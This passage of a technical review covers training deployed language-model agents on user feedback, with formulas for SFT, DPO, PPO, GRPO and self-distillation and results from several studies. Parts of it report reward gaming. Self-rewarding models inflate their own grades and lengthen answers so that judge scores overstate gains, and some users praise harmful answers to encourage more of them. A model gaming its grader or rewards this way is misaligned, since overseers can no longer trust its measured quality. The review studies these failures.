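Both methods helped, but most of the gain did not depend on what users had said. Guided rewrites beat the untrained model by 19.5 percentage points, and rewrites made without any feedback beat it by 13.8. Without the reward model's filtering, guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test. User history mattered more for personalisation, which the judge scored separately. On that measure, history-based rewards led generic ones by 61.0% to 52.7%.

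Ten participants also preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama, choosing their answers 73% and 74% of the time. Each participant compared answers at 50 points in conversations. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out the step that looked wrong in a mathematical solution but did not correct it. Training on rewrites guided by these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

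To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's. This probably weakened the signal, because a complaint about a fault in ChatGPT's answer could be attached to a Llama answer without that fault. They also used a fixed collection of old conversations. They expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users, but did not test one.

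Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained on the rewrites. Including the content of the complaint helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones.

Finding the feedback was difficult. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label every user message in a set of conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Newer models may do better, but human annotators also disagreed about some of the messages.

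### Feedback that arrives late or never

Tab's users react within seconds, but a customer may buy a product long after a shopping agent recommended it, and a bug in a coding agent's work may go unnoticed for weeks. Waiting for these outcomes gives a more accurate reward, but the developer may have released several new checkpoints by then.

The developer therefore has to choose how long to wait for a user's response. Under RLinf's ten-second rule, if a programmer studies a long suggestion for eleven seconds and then accepts it, the system has already recorded a rejection. A short limit like this trains the model toward suggestions that people can check quickly.

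Missing feedback is harder to handle because satisfied and dissatisfied users can both leave without replying. When a session ends without a reply, Zhang and colleagues use whether the customer bought anything as the feedback. In the same-day delivery example, there is neither a reply nor a purchase, and they treat this as a complete rejection. That may be right here, but customers also leave because they were only browsing or found the product elsewhere.

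Another option is to have a model judge the assistant's answer when the user's message is unclear. *WildReward* (2026) rates users' messages on a five-point scale to train reward models from real conversations. For a message such as "Okay, next question", the instructions allow the model to rate the assistant's answer instead, giving four points to a very good one and one point to a poor one. This produces many more labels, but some of them contain no feedback from the user.

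A developer could also treat any reply as a sign that the agent's message was good. Of the signals tested in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), this one led to the most controversial messages, possibly because provocative messages get replies.

### Users who are not typical

Feedback comes from the people who happen to use the product and react to it. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their logs. LMSYS, the other large collection that Liu and colleagues studied, comes from a site where people compare anonymous models, and it has more unusual cases and badly defined tasks than WildChat. A model trained on either collection learns partly from people who were testing chatbots.

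The few users who give praise may be especially unrepresentative. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues found that people often praised the model for answering a request it should have refused, and that some users on LMSYS did so to encourage more harmful answers. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward some harmful ones.

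Even sincere feedback can pull a shared model towards the majority. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. Half wanted full, informative answers, while 36% wanted short ones. Unless the context includes something like a persona, training would tend to give everyone the majority's style. A wide range of users also helps. RLHI worked better with data from 1,268 people than with the same amount from ten.

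The deployed agent also biases the training data. Zhang and colleagues' purchase data includes only sessions that ended in a sale, so customers who found nothing they wanted have no influence on that stage of training. People are also more likely to buy what the old agent showed them, so a better product that it never displayed had little chance of being recorded as the right answer.

### One signal for many steps

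A Tab suggestion is a single action, so the programmer's reaction clearly applies to it. A coding agent may take forty steps before the user sees any result. If the user then deletes the work, the cause could be a misread request at step two or a careless edit at step thirty-eight. Working out which steps were responsible is known in reinforcement learning as the credit assignment problem. The simplest approach applies the final reward to every step, which penalizes good steps in failed attempts and rewards wasted steps in successful ones. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a deployed agent may do each task only once.

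The usual alternative is process supervision, which scores each step separately, as OpenClaw-RL's judge does. This gives the agent many more signals on a long task, but the immediate result of a step can be misleading. For example, a command may run without an error but delete the wrong file.

OpenClaw-RL trains on the agent's main responses but not on background work such as organising its memory. If a bad memory note leads to a wrong answer, training can correct the answer but not how the agent writes its notes.

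Developers can also use step-level scores to find the cause of a failure before training. *ATLAS* (2026), an evaluation method for an assistant from the Chinese company Meituan, separates failures in carrying out a step from failures that develop over several turns. The developers can then decide whether to change the agent's workflow, training data or policy, and they can reuse some of the scores as rewards.

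### Consent and leaks

Most of these signals are useless without their context. A model learns little from an accepted suggestion unless the log also contains the code around it, and that code may belong to the user's employer. Conversations can include medical details or facts about people who never used the product.

Companies usually handle consent through a setting. According to ConductAtlas' *Cursor data use privacy overview*, a summary of the policy as of 9 September 2026, Cursor may train on users' code, prompts and editor actions when its Privacy Mode is off. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows training on individual users' inputs, outputs and code snippets unless they opt out. GitHub exempts business accounts and does not train on private code that is only stored on its site. Exempting businesses gives the model less evidence about the large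 private codebases in which many programmers work.

A privacy setting protects people only if they know what the software collects. In July 2026, a security researcher found that xAI's coding tool, Grok CLI, was uploading the user's entire working folder before and after each task. The uploads included passwords and the project's full history, and they continued even when the researcher told the model not to read local files. 虎嗅网's *xAI 旗下 Grok CLI 被曝默认静默上传用户完整代码仓库，引发隐私争议* (2026) reported that xAI turned off the uploads remotely without notifying users or explaining what the uploads were for.

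In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had switched on a code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing terms for their data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* described an internal inquiry from the weeks before SpaceX launched its assistant Grok Bot that month. The inquiry illustrates the risk that data collected under one company's terms will reach another company's training runs after a merger, though it does not prove a leak.

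Training creates another risk, because a network can memorise unusual text and reproduce it for somebody else. The risk probably depends on the kind of signal. Tab's reward applies to text the model wrote, whereas an RLHI rewrite may contain facts from the user's message, and training makes the model more likely to repeat them. A persona concentrates personal information even further. Zhang and colleagues anonymised their logs, which removes names but may leave a distinctive combination of details. Giving each customer a separate adapter would keep one customer's data out of another's model, but each adapter would have much less training data.

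Withdrawing consent is also difficult after training. The company can delete a conversation from its logs, but every later checkpoint still reflects the updates based on it. To remove that influence reliably, the company would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the conversation and repeat the later training without it.

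## The update rules: imitation, preference pairs, policy gradients and self-distillation

After a developer collects feedback, a training program uses it to change the model's weights. Each update rule needs a different kind of data. Imitation needs examples of good work, preference training needs pairs of better and worse answers, policy gradients need a numerical score for each attempt, and self-distillation usually needs written feedback.

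In the formulas below, x is everything in the agent's context when it acts, y is its output, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a policy with weights θ gives to that output. A language model writes y one token at a time, so the log-probability of the whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t means the tokens before the t-th. Most of the rules define a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. The program works out the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

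### Imitating successes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs. For a deployed agent, the obvious examples are its own successes. The developer keeps the attempts that passed a test or satisfied the user, discards the rest and minimises

L_SFT = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a token in a successful attempt, that token adds −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts this to 0.69.

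SFT is simple and works with any pass-or-fail check. But it doesn't use failed attempts, and it trains the agent to copy every step of a successful one, including the wasted steps. If a coding agent opened six irrelevant files before fixing a bug, training on that attempt makes it more likely to open irrelevant files again.

Imitation also depends heavily on filtering out bad examples. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B on the answers in 14,000 logged chatbot conversations without removing the bad ones. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general requests, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. The model was learning to imitate answers that were often worse than its own. Older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo had written them, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than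 half of the conversations.

Imitating only successful answers works much better. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer contest programming problems with feedback from earlier attempts in its context, then fine-tuned it on the successful answers. Its accuracy without feedback rose from 27.9% to 42.7%, slightly above GRPO's 41.2%. These accuracies were measured on the training problems, so they do not show whether the model became better at programming in general.

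### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of answers to the same request, a better one y_w and a worse one y_l. The rewrites that Jin and colleagues made from users' follow-up messages form such pairs with the original answers.

The formula comes from a common trade-off in reinforcement learning. Suppose each answer has some unknown reward r(x, y), and the developer wants high rewards without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before training. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are identical. The policy that maximises the expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference is

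π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the request, so it cancels when two answers to the same request are compared. DPO then assumes that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). Putting the trained policy in place of π* gives the loss:

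L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance of preferring the better answer is 0.5. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one raises this chance only to 0.53. A small β therefore lets the model move far from the reference before the gradient shrinks toward zero.

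DPO needs no separate reward model and no new attempts during training, which makes it convenient for stored logs. One weakness is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while the better answer becomes less probable, provided the worse one falls faster. In practice, live users also rarely see two answers to one request, so the developer usually has to generate the second answer and needs some evidence that it is better.

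### The policy gradient, with one step by hand

A policy gradient method takes attempts and their rewards, and makes the actions in an attempt more or less probable in proportion to its reward. If J is the policy's expected reward, its gradient is

∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ],

where E means the average over attempts by the current policy. Nobody has a formula for a programmer's decision to press the Tab key, but this gradient doesn't require one. The program only has to differentiate the model's own probabilities.

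For example, an autocomplete model might have a single adjustable number, the logit z, and show a suggestion with probability p = σ(z). It starts at z = 0, so p = 0.5. The model shows a suggestion and the user rejects it, which gives a reward of −0.25 under Cursor's simplified scheme.

1. The gradient of log p with respect to z is 1 − p = 0.5.
2. Multiplying by the reward gives −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125.
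3. With a step size of 1, z moves from 0 to −0.125.
4. The new probability is 1/(1 + e^0.125) ≈ 0.47.

If the user had accepted, z would have risen by 0.375 and the probability to about 0.59. Showing nothing gives a reward of 0 and leaves z unchanged. One acceptance raises the logit as much as three rejections lower it, so the steps cancel out on average when the chance of acceptance is at the 25% threshold. A real model has billions of weights in place of z, and a step that makes a suggestion less likely in one file also changes the model's behaviour in others.

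Single steps like this are very noisy, and developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline b from the reward. The difference, A = R − b, is called the advantage. Suppose every attempt at an easy task gets a reward between 0.8 and 1. The raw rewards would push up the probability of every attempt, but with a baseline of 0.9, only attempts with rewards above 0.9 are pushed up. The baseline does not change the average direction of the update as long as it does not depend on the action taken.

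When success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, a policy-gradient step without a baseline points in the same direction as an SFT step on the agent's fresh successes. Subtracting a baseline gives failures a negative advantage, so they also contribute to the update.

### PPO and GRPO

Attempts are expensive to collect, so developers often take several training steps on each batch. After the first step, the data is slightly off-policy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) corrects for this with the ratio

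w_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t),

which compares a token's current probability with its probability when the agent wrote it. PPO then maximises

min( w_t A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ).

With ε = 0.2, the clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token in a good attempt had a probability of 0.50, and earlier steps have raised it to 0.65. The ratio is now 1.3, but the clipped term caps the objective at 1.2A, so there is no gain from raising the probability further. If the attempt was bad, A is negative and the minimum is 1.3A, so training still lowers the probability. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move the policy but still lets training reverse a mistaken change. The ratios tend to be further from 1 when the data comes from a much older version of the policy.

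PPO usually takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) avoids the extra network by having the agent attempt the same task several times and comparing the results. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, give the advantage of attempt i as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If one attempt in four passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the mean is 0.25. The differences from the mean are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives 1.73 and −0.58. (Hübotter and colleagues and Mirtaheri and colleagues both use versions that leave out the division.) GRPO then puts the advantages into PPO's clipped objective, with every token in an attempt getting the same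 one.

If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. GRPO therefore works best on tasks that an agent can repeat, that can be graded reliably, and that the agent sometimes succeeds at.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation trains on directive feedback, such as an error message that points to the faulty line.

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its context. Hübotter and colleagues call their version SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation). It works in four steps:

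1. The model attempts the task.
2. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same task succeeded, f can include that attempt too.
3. The program adds f to the context and recalculates the probability of each token the model has already written. The model does not write a new answer.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with it.

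The loss is

L_SDPO = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t)] ).

The "stopgrad" keeps the teacher fixed during the step. Without it, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

SDPO is also a policy gradient in which every token has its own advantage:

A_t = log [ π_θ(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ].

In one example, the user asked for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback was "Don't include n." With that feedback in the context, the tokens that set the upper limit became less probable, and most others hardly changed. If the probability of the "+" fell from 0.6 to 0.2, for instance, its advantage would be log(0.2/0.6) ≈ −1.1. GRPO would have penalised every token in the function equally.

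SDPO can also learn before the agent has succeeded. Hübotter and colleagues tried it on nine very hard programming problems, training on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for sampling repeatedly from the frozen model and 36% for keeping the feedback in the frozen model's context.

The method works only if the model can interpret the feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The teacher changes along with the student, and those changes also need to be limited. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change freely, training eventually broke down, so they made its weights follow the student's slowly.

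Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same formula to user feedback, with the user's next message as f. In one example, a user asked for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, got "YES, water is wet." and complained that they had wanted only yes or no. The complaint lowers the probability of the unnecessary words. If the next message is on a new subject, such as "What is 27*4?", the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing. The system therefore needs no separate step to find the messages that contain feedback.

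They trained Qwen3-4B this way on the same 14,000 conversations that had harmed it under SFT. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The larger Qwen3-8B improved by less than three points on each of the five main tests. These conversations had been chosen because they contained feedback. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a random sample of conversations instead, its gains were smaller still and its mathematics and coding score fell slightly.

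Cursor uses a similar method before release. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on with hundreds of valid calls. The one bad call hardly affects the final reward. During training, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at the faulty turn and uses the model's resulting probabilities as the teacher for that turn only. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole attempt.

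Limiting the training signal to one turn may also make it more reliable. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that the signal can become fragile on long attempts, because the text drifts from what the teacher would normally write.

Fallah and colleagues have published code for live use that runs a single self-distillation step on an adapter for each piece of text feedback. The code switches between answering requests and updating the adapter, and can run on one GPU with 24 GB of memory.

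### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

Hübotter and colleagues reported that SDPO scored 48.8% on their programming test, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. That test reused the training problems with extra test cases, so Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the problems kept out of training.

| Change in accuracy on unseen problems (percentage points) | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
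| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO still produced large gains on the training problems, and most of these carried over to new test cases for the same problems, so the model had learned to solve those particular problems. Training on one science subject had a similar effect. SDPO and GRPO did about equally well on average in the subject they had trained on, but SDPO lowered average accuracy elsewhere by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

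Adhinarta and colleagues propose an explanation based on the teacher. They prove that, for a single request with a pass-or-fail reward, self-distillation and the policy gradient point in the same direction if the teacher is the ideal policy π* from the DPO derivation, with the current model as the reference. Self-distillation therefore relies on a model with feedback in its context behaving roughly like π*. To test this, they measured the cosine similarity between each method's update and the update that would raise reward on unseen problems. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and a negative value means a small step lowers that reward. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 0.12 and SDPO −0.17. SDPO's updates pointed the wrong way with very little variation from run to run.

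They also tested a related method that shows the teacher a reference solution to a mathematics problem. Replacing it with the solution to a different problem made almost no difference, and leaving the solution out often worked as well or better. Most of the improvement came from letting the teacher reason at length before answering, which the student learned to do too. A study of self-distillation should therefore include a control with irrelevant feedback, because an improvement alone does not show that the model used the feedback.

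This is strong evidence against relying on SDPO alone to improve an agent's general reasoning, and it fits the mixed results Mirtaheri and colleagues got with SDPO in four environments. It matters less for an agent that repeatedly meets the same few situations, since much of the aim there is to fit those situations closely. Adhinarta and colleagues tested only problems with checkable answers, so their results don't settle whether SDPO can learn a user's preferences from conversation.

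### OpenClaw-RL as a full system

OpenClaw-RL combines a policy gradient with self-distillation to train a live agent. Its experiments use OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on people's own computers. Its four processes run independently:

- The environment, which for a personal assistant is the user's own device, sends requests and the user's reactions.
- The policy server answers requests with the current weights.
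- The judge scores each response after seeing what happened next.
- The trainer updates the weights and passes them to the policy server at set points.

The personal-assistant experiments used eight graphics processors: four for training, two for answering requests and two for the judge. The trainer ran an update after every 16 responses.

The majority of the judge's votes (+1, 0 or −1) becomes the reward. The judge also condenses any usable correction into a short hint, which the program adds to the original prompt to make a teacher, as in SDPO. The loss for each token is

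L = w_RL · L_GRPO + w_OPD · L_OPD,

where L_GRPO is PPO's clipped loss, L_OPD is the distillation loss, and both weights w are 1 by default. The label "GRPO" is a little misleading here. Each live request gets one response, so there is no group to compare it with, and Wang and colleagues simply use the judge's vote as the advantage. The distillation term applies only when there is a hint.

A vague hint can make the teacher's predictions very different from anything the model would write, which can make training unstable. The system therefore generates three candidate hints and chooses the one for which the teacher's most probable next tokens best match the model's. It also caps the difference between the teacher's and the model's log-probabilities. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, choosing hints at random raised the average number of sessions needed to learn a user's preferences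 from 12.5 to 16.1.

In the main experiment, language models simulated three users. A student wanted homework answers without signs of AI writing, such as bold text and numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The users' opening messages never mentioned these preferences. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average over the three users.

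| Sessions needed | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Combined loss | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Policy gradient alone ("GRPO") | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Distillation alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (a memory system) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Distillation alone was slow, probably because it learns nothing from the many turns without a hint. Adding it to the policy gradient still saved several sessions. Hübotter and colleagues had found less benefit from a similar mixture, which helped a very small model but slightly worsened Qwen3-8B's performance.

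Training was faster than the memory system Mem0 only when the three users shared a model. With a separate model for each user, it was practically no faster, and for the student it was clearly slower (19.2 sessions against 13.4). Wang and colleagues suggest that the three preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others. A simpler explanation for part of the gain may be that a shared model gets updates from three people's sessions. The users also gave the agent different kinds of work, so their preferences rarely conflicted. Two people who wanted opposite styles for the same task might slow each other down.

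All of these users were simulated, and the policy was a 4-billion-parameter model. The users' preferences were also easy to recognise and more consistent than those of real people. The teaching assistant, for example, rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens. In a further test, the 32-billion-parameter model needed 12.5 sessions, so the larger model did not learn faster.

### Online Experiential Learning

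Both parts of OpenClaw-RL need a judge model to interpret each reaction. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a judge nor a reward. Its method collects text records of the agent's attempts, extracts general lessons from them and trains the lessons into the weights.

In the first stage, the agent works on the user's side and the developer collects its trajectories. The model reads them one at a time, along with the lessons it has written so far, and adds new ones. If e_i is the list after trajectory i, and e′_i is what the model adds, then

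e_i = [e_(i−1); e′_i],

which just means that each new lesson goes at the end of the list. The program repeats the process ten times with different random seeds to produce ten lists.

The second stage is context distillation, which trains a model to act without some text in its context as it would with it. The developer collects a second set of trajectories and cuts each one off just before one of the agent's moves. The student continues from that point without the lessons. A frozen copy of the model, with one of the lists e in its context, is the teacher. The loss is the average over the student's tokens of

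KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y_<t) ).

This loss is nearly the same as SDPO's, except that f is feedback on one attempt, while e contains lessons from many. Because the student writes only one move from each starting point, training never needs access to the user's environment. The improved model is then redeployed to users and collects the next round of trajectories.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on two small text games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The table shows the percentage of games won in experiments on the first round of learning.

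| | Lessons or records in context | After training them into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B: no experience | 7.5 | – |
| Sokoban: raw trajectories | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Sokoban: extracted lessons | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B: no experience | 7.3 | – |
| Frozen Lake: lessons from a larger model | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Frozen Lake: its own lessons | 23.8 | 31.1 |

Training the model on the lessons worked better than putting the same lessons in its context, even though the teacher was the model with the lessons in its context. Training uses a second set of games, so the student practises applying the lessons in situations they did not come from. Later rounds improved results further, and by the third round on Frozen Lake the model's answers were about 30% shorter than at the start.

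Raw trajectories were nearly useless when trained into the weights and only slightly more useful in the context. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that raw records in context did help, but they used a larger model, and their best rule kept only successful attempts. A model's own lessons were valuable here, whereas in the customer-service experiment by Tablan and colleagues, Mistral Large did better with rules from a stronger model. Dong and colleagues suggest that a larger model's lessons may describe strategies that a very small model can't carry out.

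The "no reward" description needs some qualification, because the games' text feedback shows when a move hits a wall, leads into a hole or reaches the goal. The trajectories therefore contain plain evidence of success and failure. An office agent might send a poor report and get no response, which would leave the model little to base its lessons on. The method also used between 1,280 and 6,400 training samples a round, which is a lot for such small games.

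An earlier paper in the same series, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), used this kind of training on mathematics problems as well as the two games, again without correct answers. The teacher's context can also hold a demonstration of the task, as in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), where the student attempts the task without seeing the demonstration. In all these methods the student trains on its own outputs, which tends to reduce forgetting.

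### Matching the rule to the feedback

The choice of rule depends mostly on what feedback the developer can get, and whether the agent can repeat the task.

| Feedback available | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, reliably identified | SFT on the successes | Ignores failures and copies wasted steps |
| A better and a worse answer to the same request | DPO | Someone usually has to produce the second answer |
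| One score for each live attempt | Policy gradient, with PPO's clipping | Noisy, so it needs many attempts |
| Scores for repeated attempts at the same task | GRPO | Learns nothing when all attempts score the same |
| Error messages or written corrections | SDPO | Can fit familiar problems without improving on new ones |
| Frequent scores and occasional corrections | OpenClaw-RL's combined loss | Needs a judge that reads reactions correctly |
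| A worked example | Self-distillation with the example in the teacher's context | Someone has to supply the example |
| Text records that show what happened, without scores | Online Experiential Learning | The records must reveal success or failure |

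## Training on the agent's own judgement of its work

Every update rule needs feedback, and a deployed agent often gets none. The model can then supply its own reward by grading its answers, comparing several attempts or measuring its confidence. These methods often raise accuracy at first, sometimes as much as training on correct answers does. But in long runs, accuracy has repeatedly fallen again, in some cases to almost zero.

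### Grading its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both writer and grader. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each round of self-rewarding then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
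3. The same model grades every answer out of five against a written rubric. It does this three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

The improved model writes and grades the answers in the next round. The table shows its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, how often its grades put two answers in the same order as people did, and the average length of its answers.

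| | Win rate | Agreement with people | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became a slightly better grader without any new grading examples. But its answers more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so the win rates probably overstate the improvement. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to correct this weakness in maths by having the model judge each step of a solution separately.

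*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the model's grading, on the theory that answers soon stop improving if the grading doesn't improve. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, grades each answer eleven times. It then takes the answer whose grades vary most, compares its written judgements of that answer in pairs, and decides which judgement in each pair followed the rubric better. DPO trains the model on these pairs of judgements as well as on pairs of answers. To keep answers short, the method uses the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the preferred one.

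After four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without training the grader reached 35.5%, so ordinary self-grading accounted for most of the gain. Training the grader also made it give higher scores. When comparing two of its judgements, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% a round later. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one.

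### Letting the attempts vote

If a task has a short final answer, the model can attempt it many times and treat the most common answer as correct. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 64 attempts at each question and trained the model on half of the attempts with GRPO. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The questions came from the benchmarks used for testing, but the model never saw the correct answers.

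After training on its own votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% accuracy on the competition problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on others, so the model had not just memorised its votes.

Part of the gain probably came from more concise answers. Before training, a smaller version of the model did worse on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3%). Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, which suggests that many ran on without finishing. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy on those problems to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

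Zuo and colleagues also explain how a vote can help even when it is usually wrong. On AIME, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were scattered, so most wrong attempts did not match the wrong majority answer and correctly received 0. The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because if a model is right 12.9% of the time, giving every attempt a 0 would be correct about 87% of the time and would teach it nothing.

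### Why a vote amplifies what the model already leans towards

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, the model votes 15 times, and each vote is right with probability p. The chance that at least eight votes are right is

Σ C(15, k) p^k (1 − p)^(15−k), summed over k = 8 to 15,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of 15. When p is 60%, the majority is right about 79% of the time. When p is 40%, it is right only about 21% of the time. Training on the majority answer then moves single attempts the same way. If they became right 79% of the time, the next vote would be right more than 99% of the time. If they fell to 21%, the next vote would almost always be wrong.

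He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive a similar result from the ideal policy behind DPO. If the majority answer now has probability p, the ideal policy for that vote gives it

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.80, and another round makes it 0.92. A real update covers only part of that distance, but repeated updates approach 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning. Nothing in the formula depends on whether that answer is correct.

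He and colleagues then trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 problems, the model became more confident in its first answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Most real questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with far less than half the votes if the rest are split among many wrong answers. It loses when the model keeps making the same mistake, which *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as especially likely on complex reasoning tasks.

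### Confidence as the reward

A program or a report has no short answer to vote on. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward the model's confidence instead, in a method called Intuitor. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average over all tokens of

KL(U ‖ p),

where p is the model's prediction for the next token and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 60/40 prediction scores 0.02 and a 90/10 prediction scores 0.51. GRPO then makes the more confident attempts in each group more likely.

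The table compares rewards for Qwen2.5-3B after training on mathematics problems. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
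| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

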